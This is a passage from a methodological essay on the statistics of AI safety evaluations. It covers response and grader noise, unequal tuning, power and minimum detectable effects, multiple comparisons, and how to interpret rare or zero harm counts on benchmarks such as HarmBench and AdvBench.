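Wang compared many pairs of models on several capability tests and found that R was larger than P in most cases. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error due to questions was usually less than half of that due to responses, which makes P less than a quarter of R. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth. In such cases, averaging several responses per question gives much of the benefit of a larger test. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, a typical pair of models had to differ by 8 points to reach significance in a paired test with one response per problem, and by 2 to 4 points after averaging.

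Sampling more responses per question helps little once R/m is small compared with P. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited responses would lower it only to 6.6 points by the same formula.

Agents add more response noise, because a small early difference can change the course of a long task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points, so the standard deviation of the gap between two such agents would be above 2.1 points.

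Comparisons on small task sets are especially vulnerable to run-to-run variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. One task, with a difference of 0.300, accounted for the whole lead. After three repeats per configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035.

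Wang's ratios come from tests with right and wrong answers and may not hold for harmful requests. A request that the model refuses every time adds nothing to R, and many of the prompts in Larsen's study were like this. The variation was concentrated in certain topics. The most common label covered fewer than 16 of 20 responses for 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A team with a limited budget could therefore sample more responses to prompts on borderline topics, as long as every prompt keeps the same weight in the average.

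The share of prompts whose label changed at least once fell from 24.9% with three labels to 17.8% with two when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

Lowering the temperature can reduce response noise without extra sampling. At temperature zero, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of five on 98.7% of Larsen's prompts, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. But Miller advises against it unless the lower temperature is the one of interest, because it can turn response variance into prompt variance, which resampling cannot reduce. Suppose a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0, which triples the variance to 1/4. The average score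 can change too. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the score rises from 67% to 75% without any change in the model.

Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Responses contributed more noise than questions at temperature 0.8 and less at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

### Errors by automated graders

Grading the same responses again often adds little noise. When Schreiber and Goldstein ran their grader twice, it gave identical scores 94% of the time. But its agreement with a second language model was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

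An error that the grader makes every time changes the gap itself. Suppose that it catches 90% of harmful responses and clears 95% of harmless ones. For a true harm rate θ, it reports on average

0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ) = 0.05 + 0.85θ.

The 0.05 cancels when one harm rate is subtracted from the other, but the measured gap is only 0.85 times the true gap, so a gap of 4 points appears as 3.4. The relative improvement is understated more, because false alarms raise both measured harm rates. Here a one-third reduction in harm looks like a 22% reduction.

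| | True harm rate | Reported, same errors for both methods | Reported, more false alarms for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Method B | 8% | 11.8% | 15.5% |
| Gap (points) | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.3 |

In the last column, the grader flags 9% of B's harmless responses instead of 5%, perhaps because B discusses the dangerous topic while declining to help. This reverses the order of the methods. Most responses are harmless, so a small difference in the false alarm rate has a large effect on the gap between the methods.

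Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the first kind of distortion by solving the equation for θ. If q₁ is the share of harmful responses the grader catches, q₀ the share of harmless ones it clears, and p the reported harm rate, the corrected rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

People have to label some responses to estimate q₀ and q₁, and the confidence interval from Lee and colleagues includes the uncertainty in those estimates. When the errors are equal on both sides, the correction divides the gap by 0.85. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled responses, the uncertainty in that divisor adds a standard error of only about 0.2 points to a four-point gap. Division enlarges the ordinary standard error by the same factor as the gap, so the correction doesn't make a non-significant result significant.

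Assuming that a grader has the same error rates on both models can make a corrected comparison less accurate than an uncorrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The better model led by 4.8 points, but two language models acting as graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates moved the estimates further from the truth, to 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which for one of the models was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, so it magnified the error from using shared rates.

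An alternative called PPI++ estimates each model's performance from human labels on a sample of its own responses, and uses the grader only to make the estimate more precise. It put the right model ahead but overstated the lead, at roughly 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. A difference near zero does not guarantee that the grader will compare the models correctly. On maths questions, where the interval for the difference included zero and the models were truly almost equal, both graders' scores still showed a significant gap of about 4 points.

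Graders of harmfulness may have the same problem, since a new defence often changes how a model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such graders on responses to adversarial attacks, across different models and defences, and found that on average they were only slightly better than chance. With a grader that poor, the divisor is close to zero and no correction helps. Errors also seem to depend on the model. In Larsen's data, the grader gave different verdicts on two identical copies of a response for 0.4% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. A team comparing two safety methods should therefore have people label responses from both without knowing which method produced each response.

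### Unequal tuning

A researcher who develops a new method usually tries many learning rates, data mixtures and stopping points before choosing a final combination, but runs the baseline with its published settings. This gives the new method two advantages that an error bar on the final scores does not account for.

When a researcher tries many settings and picks the best, its result is partly luck. Suppose the researcher tries 20 settings that all work equally well, and harm rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of the 20 runs will have a harm rate 5.6 points below that of a typical run. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and testing it on new prompts removes this advantage.

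The other is that tuning improves a method, and the improvement remains when the method is retrained. The baseline might have improved as much with the same tuning. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, stopping DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8 of 40 avoided a significant rise in misalignment and kept at least 93% of what the model had learned about the task. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment. A new defence with a carefully chosen stopping point could therefore beat ordinary fine-tuning at 40 steps even if the defence itself had no effect.

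Differences in scoring can have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for one algorithm, CURL, used its best evaluation scores instead of its final ones. When they scored an older algorithm the same way, its results were far better than CURL's published ones. Bouthillier and colleagues cite research on recommender systems, network pruning and metric learning in which properly controlling tuning and similar factors changed the conclusions of earlier comparisons.

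The remedy is to give both methods the same number of trials and the same search procedure, choose settings on prompts outside the test set, and report how many settings were tried for each method. Even then, the search result depends partly on chance. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, repeating an automatic search produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights. If a team tunes once and then retrains many times, every run uses the settings that one search happened to find. Additional runs therefore eventually stop reducing the uncertainty, as extra random splits did in cross-validation.

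### What one training run can support

Many safety methods use only short fine-tuning runs, which are practical to repeat. Each of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs took about 40 steps on 5,400 examples, and they repeated the runs on models with up to 671 billion parameters. Probes and small classifiers take even less compute to train. Cost is mainly a problem for pretraining and long reinforcement learning. Retraining a very large model five times in these ways is beyond most budgets, and requiring it would leave much safety research to a few companies.

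Teams that can do only a few runs should vary everything they can from run to run, including the seed, the data order and the sample of training data. In one of Bouthillier and colleagues' comparisons, 100 runs took 21 hours with a single round of tuning and 1,070 hours with new tuning for each run. When the runs shared one round of tuning and varied only the initial weights, 100 of them were as informative as at most about two fully independent repeats. When they varied everything except the tuning, 100 of them were as informative as between 2 and 100 independent repeats, depending on the task.

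A team with a single run per method must estimate T another way. One option is to train a smaller model repeatedly, although variation may change with size. Another is to compare the last checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of the single run, which requires no extra training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained a one-billion-parameter model ten times with different initial weights and ten times with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. Checkpoints are a less suitable substitute for repeated runs in short fine-tuning. Misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs was often still developing in the later steps, so differences between those checkpoints would reflect a trend as well as noise.

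A team with no estimate of T, the standard deviation between runs, can still report how small T would have to be for its conclusion to hold. In the running example, the four-point gap has a standard error of 1.3 points from prompts and responses. The difference between recipes would remain significant only if T were below about 1.1 points. If T were 3 points, a single pair of runs would need to differ by about 8.7 points to be significant. One run per method can therefore support a claim that a recipe lowers the harm rate from 40% to 5%, unless training is extremely unstable. For a fall from 12% to 8%, it supports only a claim about the two models tested.

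## Power calculations: sample size and the minimum detectable effect

Before collecting data, a team that can predict its standard error can calculate the smallest difference its study would detect, called the minimum detectable effect (MDE). At the usual error rates, the MDE is 2.8 standard errors. For models A and B, tested on the same 400 harmful requests, the MDE is 3.7 percentage points.

### The formula

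A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the estimated gap lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would get an estimate below that threshold, so power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be large enough that 80% of estimates exceed the threshold. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true gap has to exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors:

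MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE.

For other error rates, the two numbers become z_{α/2} and z_β, where α is the significance level and β is one minus the power. The table applies the formula to standard errors from earlier sections.

| Comparison of A and B with 400 prompts | Standard error (points) | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, separate prompts for each | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Two models, same prompts | 1.3 | 3.7 |
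| Two models, same prompts, 40 requests in ten wordings (correlation 0.3) | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Two recipes, one run each, runs varying by 3 points | 4.4 | 12.4 |

With the same 400 prompts, we can detect a fairly small gap between two finished models, but we can detect a gap between two recipes only if it is larger than A's harm rate.

The MDE is higher than the threshold for significance. In the paired analysis, an estimated gap of 3 points would be significant, because it exceeds 1.96 × 1.3, or about 2.6. But if the true gap were 3 points, only about 63% of studies would find a significant difference.

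To get the sample size, write the standard error as √(V/n), where V is the variance of the per-prompt differences, and solve for n:

n = 2.80² × V / δ² = 7.85 × V / δ²,

where δ is the gap the team wants to detect. Because δ is squared, halving it takes four times as many prompts. If A and B have different outcomes on 7% of prompts, a paired study needs 336 prompts to detect a gap of four points, about 1,370 for two points and about 5,490 for one. With separate prompts, detecting four points would take 880 for each model.

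The same rule explains a calculation in *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which compared ways of storing a language model's memories. With 172 paired observations, the MDE was about 0.033, or about 3.7 times the observed difference of 0.009. Detecting a true difference of 0.009 would therefore take roughly 14 times as much data.

### Guessing the inputs

Before the study, the team has to choose δ and guess V. Jarmak recommends setting δ to the smallest change that would alter the decision, not the difference the team hopes to report. That value can be hard to justify. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) planned to detect a 25% reduction in a chatbot's persuasiveness but acknowledges having "no scientific justification for this number". A team in this position can at least compare the sample sizes that several values of δ would require.

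A pilot can be used to estimate V. For a paired comparison of harm rates, V depends mainly on the share of discordant prompts. Suppose four of 50 pilot prompts are discordant, or 8%. Detecting a four-point gap would then take about 385 prompts. But the 95% interval for that share extends to 19%, which would require about 910. A small pilot can therefore lead to a badly undersized study, so Jarmak advises adding a margin. If the claim is about recipes, the pilot is also needed to estimate the variation between training runs, and Jarmak cites advice to use at least 20 runs for this.

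A team can use results from older systems instead of running a pilot. Qiu tested this on SWE-bench Verified, using results from ten randomly chosen coding systems to predict how much precision a 40-task score loses when the tasks come from only a few repositories. For two, four and eight repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems. Forty tasks split evenly between two repositories gave only as much precision as about 26 random ones. However, the loss varied considerably between systems, so a team should recalculate it once it has its own results.

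A pilot is a poor source for δ because its estimated effect is very noisy and teams are more likely to continue after an encouraging result. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) checked how its planned power would change if the true effect were smaller than the pilot's. With 524 attacks, power was 96% for the full pilot effect and 79% for three quarters of it. For half the pilot effect, 1,310 attacks gave 87% power, and for a quarter of it, no sample size in the tested range was enough.

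### More responses per question

When a test set has a fixed number of questions, the team can still lower the MDE by sampling several responses to each. With K responses per question from each model, Miller gives

MDE = (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/n),

where ω² is the variance between questions of the true difference between the models, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single response.

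Miller's example has 198 questions. Each model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes each response variance 1/6, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Miller sets ω² to 1/9, which produces the fall from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points mentioned earlier.

The value of 1/9 is an arithmetic slip. Each model's chances have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24, or 1/12. With that correction, the MDE falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points:

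| Responses per question | MDE (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 |

Raising K can lower the MDE only to a floor, because K divides only the response variances. Even if the team knew each model's exact chance of success on all 198 questions, another 198 questions would give a somewhat different gap. The floor here is 5.7 points, compared with 6.6 using Miller's value. If the team could write new questions instead, using ten times as many with one response each would lower the MDE to 4.1 points, with the same total number of responses as ten for each of the original 198.

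The slip also affects Miller's recommendation that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. The recommendation is based on a calculation that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions when there is no response noise. The corrected figure is 727, but real evaluations usually have response noise, which raises the number needed.

### What low power does to significant results

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose B's true harm rate is 2 points below A's, and a team tests the models on separate prompts, estimating the gap with a standard error of 2.1 points. Power is then about 16%. An estimate has to exceed 4.1 points to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction is more than twice the true gap.

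| True gap (points) | Power | Average size of a significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5.0 | 5.0 times | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 5.2 | 2.6 times | 1% |
| 4 | 48% | 5.8 | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 6 | 82% | 6.7 | 1.1 times | almost none |

The average significant estimate is nearly the same for true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 points, because it depends mostly on the significance threshold. If teams publish only significant results, a reader of several such studies could conclude that the method reliably gains five points.

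Low power also raises the share of significant results that are false. Suppose 20 of 100 new methods truly lower the harm rate by 2 points and the other 80 have no effect. At 16% power, about three of the 20 and four of the 80 would give a significant result, so more than half of the significant results would be false. At 80% power, about 16 of the 20 and four of the 80 would give a significant result, so about a fifth would be false.

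*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls errors in an estimate's direction type S and errors in its magnitude type M. It recommends calculating the risk of both before and after a study, using a guess about the true effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these quantities don't help in designing or interpreting studies, and recommends testing whether the effect exceeds a stated minimum while controlling the false positive rate. With this test, the paired study would need about 600 prompts instead of 336 to show that B is more than one point safer when it is truly four points safer. The test addresses the concern that a significant gap might be trivial, but it doesn't stop significant estimates from exaggerating the true effect, because they still have to clear a threshold.

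The guess about the true effect used in a power calculation has to come from outside the study. Jarmak calls it circular to calculate power from the observed effect, because the result only restates the p value. An estimate exactly at the 5% threshold gives a power of 50%, whatever the sample size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether people's forecasts take on the errors of AI forecasts, reports 23% power at its observed effect. This is just another way of expressing that the estimate was 0.92 standard errors from zero.

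### The 2020 study of language benchmarks

Much of the current concern about power in language model research goes back to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), which examined whether standard test sets were large enough to detect the improvements researchers claimed. Calculating the MDE for McNemar's test requires knowing how often two models agree, but most papers gave only accuracy scores, so Card and colleagues had to estimate agreement. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, and obtained the individual predictions of ten strong models. They used these data to fit regressions that predicted the typical improvement and the agreement between models, then calculated the MDE.

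| GLUE test | Examples | MDE (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed improvement was well below the minimum detectable effect. The best model on SST-2 was already 97.2% accurate, so a new model would have had to remove more than a third of the remaining errors for the comparison to have 80% power. Across all the comparisons, Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. They based these predictions on published improvements, which selection may have exaggerated, so the true power could have been lower.

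In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had an estimated 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. Studies using human ratings had less power. The most common design at a major 2019 conference, with three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming typical variation.

These tests are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies find the same problem elsewhere. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds it in safety test sets when harmful responses are rare. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much the wording of a prompt changes an AI grader's verdicts. On three of its four tasks, the MDE exceeded the observed effect in 36 of 68 cases. This comparison is also partly circular, because it amounts to checking whether an estimate is below 2.8 standard errors. Some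 of those 36 effects could still be statistically significant. The result still justifies the paper's choice to base its main claims on pooled data.

### Several comparisons at once

Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If a team tests 20 variants at the 5% level, all as safe as the baseline, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that probability at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee with a little more power. It compares the smallest p value with 0.05/m for m tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p value above its threshold.

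A stricter threshold raises the MDE. For the paired comparison of A and B, the Bonferroni correction has these effects:

| Number of tests | Significance level | MDE in standard errors | MDE (points) | Prompts to detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.80 | 3.7 | 336 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.42 | 4.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 3.86 | 5.1 | 639 |
| 666 | 0.000075 | 4.80 | 6.3 | 986 |

The last row uses the number of tests in a study of survey simulation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) had 37 language models answer a survey in the role of real employees, which gives 666 pairs of models to compare. With 100 shared respondents, the MDE for one paired test is 2.80/√100, or 0.28 standard deviations. Correcting for all 666 pairs raises it to 0.48. That value applies to the first and strictest step of the Holm procedure, so later steps can detect slightly smaller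 differences.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can cancel the benefit of pairing. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), which scored 79 models on 80 shared items, pairing lowered the smallest detectable gap in a single test from 0.069 to 0.041, but correcting for 1,653 pairs of models raised it to 0.078.

Comparing methods within subgroups requires even more data, because each subgroup contains only part of the sample. If the 400 prompts fall into ten equal categories of harm, the standard error in each category is √10 times as large, and the significance threshold must be stricter to account for ten tests. Together, these raise the MDE from 3.7 points overall to about 15 points per category. A finding of "no significant difference in any category" would therefore be almost no evidence that the methods perform equally well in each category.

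How much a correction for multiple comparisons raises the minimum detectable effect (MDE) depends on which tests the researchers correct together. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, corrected its three main effects as one family, 12 more detailed effects as another and 216 narrow ones as a third. The main effects pool the most data and receive the mildest correction, and the study could detect main effects as small as 2 or 3 points. The MDE for the 12 detailed effects was as high as 10 points.

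*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) did not correct for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that it used a single pooled test for its main hypothesis and its comparisons of individual models were exploratory. That is reasonable if the researchers chose the main test before seeing the data. The paper also gives weight to five of its six models moving in the same direction. At least five of six would agree in either direction 22% of the time by chance alone, so this adds little to the pooled result.

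Researchers can also drop tests that cannot reach significance. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) excluded every comparison with fewer than 20 discordant pairs, which left 930 of 1,758. With a Bonferroni correction for all 1,758 tests, McNemar's exact test could not reach significance with fewer than 17 discordant pairs, even if all of them favoured the same side. This filter doesn't choose tests by their results, which would be cheating, because the number of discordant pairs doesn't show which side is ahead.

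### Power by simulation

The formula assumes that the estimate is roughly normal and the standard error well known. When either assumption fails, a team can estimate power by simulating the whole study. Following the procedure of Card and colleagues, a simulation for A and B would work like this:

1. Choose a true gap and a share of discordant prompts, for example 5.5% on which only A fails and 1.5% on which only B fails.
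2. Draw outcomes for 400 prompts with those probabilities.
3. Run the planned test, here McNemar's.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and count how often the result is significant and in the right direction.

That share is the power. To find the MDE, the team repeats the procedure with different gaps until the share reaches 80%. With 1,000 simulated studies, a power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, used 200 simulated studies per setting, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. It also repeated the simulation under a range of assumed distributions, because the results depend on those assumptions.

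A small number of clusters is a common reason to estimate power by simulation. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) ran 1,772 prediction markets in which teams of three AI agents traded on private information. Only 12 different teams took part, and a few markets ended with extremely wrong prices. Galanis avoided the standard power formulas because they treat the markets as independent.

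The simulation kept the experiment's design, added a known effect to the outcomes, and redrew the random errors 1,000 times. Each error had one part shared by all of a team's markets and one part specific to each market. Galanis applied the same small-sample test to each redraw as in the main analysis. With no added effect, the test gave a false positive 4% to 7% of the time, close enough to 5% to trust the test.

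| Treatment | 2.8 × reported standard error | Simulated MDE |
|---|---|---|
| Letting agents post comments | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Telling agents to plan ahead | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Six rounds of trading instead of three | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The simple formula underestimated the MDE for the second treatment and overestimated it for the third, probably because a standard error estimated from 12 teams is imprecise. The simulation gives every team the same treatment effect. If longer trading helped some teams and hurt others, the real MDE for the third treatment would be higher than 2.03.

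Galanis also found a case where the study could easily have missed even a perfect treatment. In one type of market, the median error was 0.28, but the MDE for telling agents to plan ahead was 0.38. By the simple formula, the study had only about 54% power to detect a treatment that eliminated the error.

When a simulation isn't worth the effort, replacing the normal values with those of a t distribution gives a rough correction. The multiplier rises from 2.80 to about 3.08 with 12 independent clusters, and to about 3.7 with five.

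### Choosing the error rates

By convention, studies accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss (80% power). Raising power to 90% increases the MDE by about 16% if the sample size is fixed, or the required sample by a third if the MDE is fixed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which used a one-sided test, the MDE was 0.063 at 80% power and 0.074 at 90%.

The conventional balance between false positives and misses suits a researcher proposing a new method, since a false claim can mislead many others, while someone else may later find an improvement the researcher missed. It suits a release check less well. If a developer tests whether an update has raised a model's harm rate, a false positive delays a harmless update, but a miss exposes users to a more harmful model.

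One alternative is to choose the error rates that minimize expected cost. Let q be the probability that the update raises the harm rate by the amount in question. The expected cost is then

q × (chance of a miss) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − q) × (chance of a false alarm) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that 10% of updates raise the harm rate by 3.3 points and the rest have no effect, and that a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The developer uses the paired test on 400 prompts and looks only for increases. Swapping the two conventional error rates requires no extra data:

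| Rule | Estimated rise that triggers an alarm | False alarms | Misses | Expected cost (one false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.2 points | 5% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Swapped | 1.1 points | 20% | 5% | 0.28 |

The swapped rule does less expected harm than the conventional rule if a miss is more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and more if the ratio is below nine.

The case for fixed conventions is that these inputs are hard to know and easy to manipulate. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a harmful response, and a developer who wants to release an update can assume it is small. A delay also hurts mostly the developer, while users suffer most of the harm from a miss. A common threshold lets outsiders compare studies without accepting each team's values, and it limits false positives whatever the true value of q. These are good reasons to keep the 5% threshold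 for published claims that one method is safer than another. The expected-cost approach is better for release decisions, provided that the developer fixes the inputs and the threshold before seeing the results.

A developer can also keep the conventional error rates but reverse the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is now that the update raises the harm rate by at least some margin, such as 3 points, and the developer may release the update only after rejecting that hypothesis. The chance of approving an update that is 3 points worse is at most 5%, and a study that is too small tends to block the release instead of permitting it. If the update leaves the harm rate unchanged and 7% of prompts are discordant, the developer needs about 480 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 2 points, the developer needs about 1,080.

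## Benchmark audits: rare harms and results of zero

The power calculations for models A and B assumed harm rates of around 10%. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, it produces about four failures in a set of 400, and a method that halves the harm rate prevents about two of them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an audit by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, examines whether eight widely used evaluation suites are large enough to detect such an improvement.

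For each suite and harm rate, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model with that rate and a model with half that rate. At a harm rate of 1%, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). It was 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts). At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

These percentages come from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. At the 1% rate, 80% power requires 3,679 prompts per method with this test and about 4,670 with the usual two-sided test. A two-sided test would lower HarmBench's power to about 13%. It would also change the result at 8%, because it needs about 550 prompts there, slightly more than AdvBench has.

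In the simulations, the suites differ only in their number of prompts. Kaur applied the same published estimates of harm rates to every suite, so the audit does not measure how often any model fails on them. At least two of the eight don't measure harm rates. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless, and a model fails one by refusing it. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. These two supply both ends of the published range. Kaur acknowledges the mismatch and defends the common scale because developers cite all eight to support the same kind of claim. The figures for HarmBench and AdvBench are more relevant to harmful responses. On those two suites, the chance of detecting a halved harm rate is about one in five.

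### Testing both methods on the same prompts

Kaur's simulations draw the two models' results independently, as if each model were tested on different prompts. Teams usually test both models on the same prompts, which lets them use a paired test that can require far fewer prompts.

Testing both methods on the same prompts saves the most prompts when the better method fails only where the other one also fails. Suppose A fails on 1% of prompts and B fails on half of those. Then 0.5% of prompts are discordant, all of them failures of A alone. McNemar's exact test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063 for five such prompts and 0.031 for six, so the team needs at least six to get p below 0.05. For an 80% chance of finding six or more, the expected number must be about 7.9, which requires 7.9/0.005, or about 1,580 prompts. That is a third of the 4,670 that each method needs with separate prompts.

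This is the best case. If half of B's failures are on prompts that A handles safely, the team needs about 3,100 prompts. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed.

Pairing also does little for a small suite, even in the best case:

| Prompts | Separate prompts, one-sided test | Same prompts, exact two-sided test, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (HarmBench) | 18.7% | 2% |
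| 520 (AdvBench) | 22.6% | 5% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench) | 59.3% | 95% |

With 400 prompts, the team should expect two discordant prompts and will rarely get six. The audit's power estimate is higher partly because its test uses a normal approximation, which treats three failures against none as significant. An exact test gives that split a one-sided p value of 0.125.

The mid-p version of McNemar's test is less strict than the exact test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. The mid-p version's rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, so they recommend it and advise against the exact test. With the mid-p version, five discordant prompts are enough for significance if they all favor the same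 model, and the best case takes about 1,340 prompts instead of 1,580. However, the mid-p version doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of 5% or less. When exactly five prompts are discordant, all five will favor the same model 6% of the time even if the two models are equally safe.

### What a result of zero proves

A safe enough model will often have no failures on a test set. Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds them that after n cases without a complication, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n.

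The rule comes from the probability that a model with harm rate p produces no failures on n independent prompts, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n. Bounding the rate below 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures. No failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts would bound it below about 0.57%, or one in 174. A single failure raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so one failure in 299 prompts raises the bound to about 1.6%.

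Without further assumptions, a clean result cannot establish anything stronger than the bound. A model that gives a harmful response to one prompt in 1,000 still has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench.

If both methods have clean results, no prompts are discordant, and the same rule applies to the share of discordant prompts. On 520 prompts, this puts the gap between the methods below 0.57 percentage points in either direction. That may be enough for a team that only cares about large differences. But A could have a harm rate of 0.5% and B a rate of 0.05%, and these results would not show that B is ten times safer.

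A result of zero is also a problem for Bayesian analysis, because the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. After 520 clean prompts, the expected harm rate is 0.19% under a uniform prior and 0.10% under the Jeffreys prior, both common defaults. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that different default priors can lead to conflicting advice. They recommend a prior based on what the analyst knows, and they caution that using a 95% upper bound as a "conservative" estimate can have the opposite effect in later calculations. For example, a team that enters the upper bound of 0.57% as the current model's harm rate would overstate the benefit of replacing it.

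### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is an elevated p. Under the other, it is an acceptable rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. After n independent prompts without a failure, the ratio is

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability falls to 7%.

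With exactly one failure, the ratio is 1/r times the clean ratio for n − 1 prompts. The table shows both ratios for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. A ratio above 1 is evidence of elevated risk.

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

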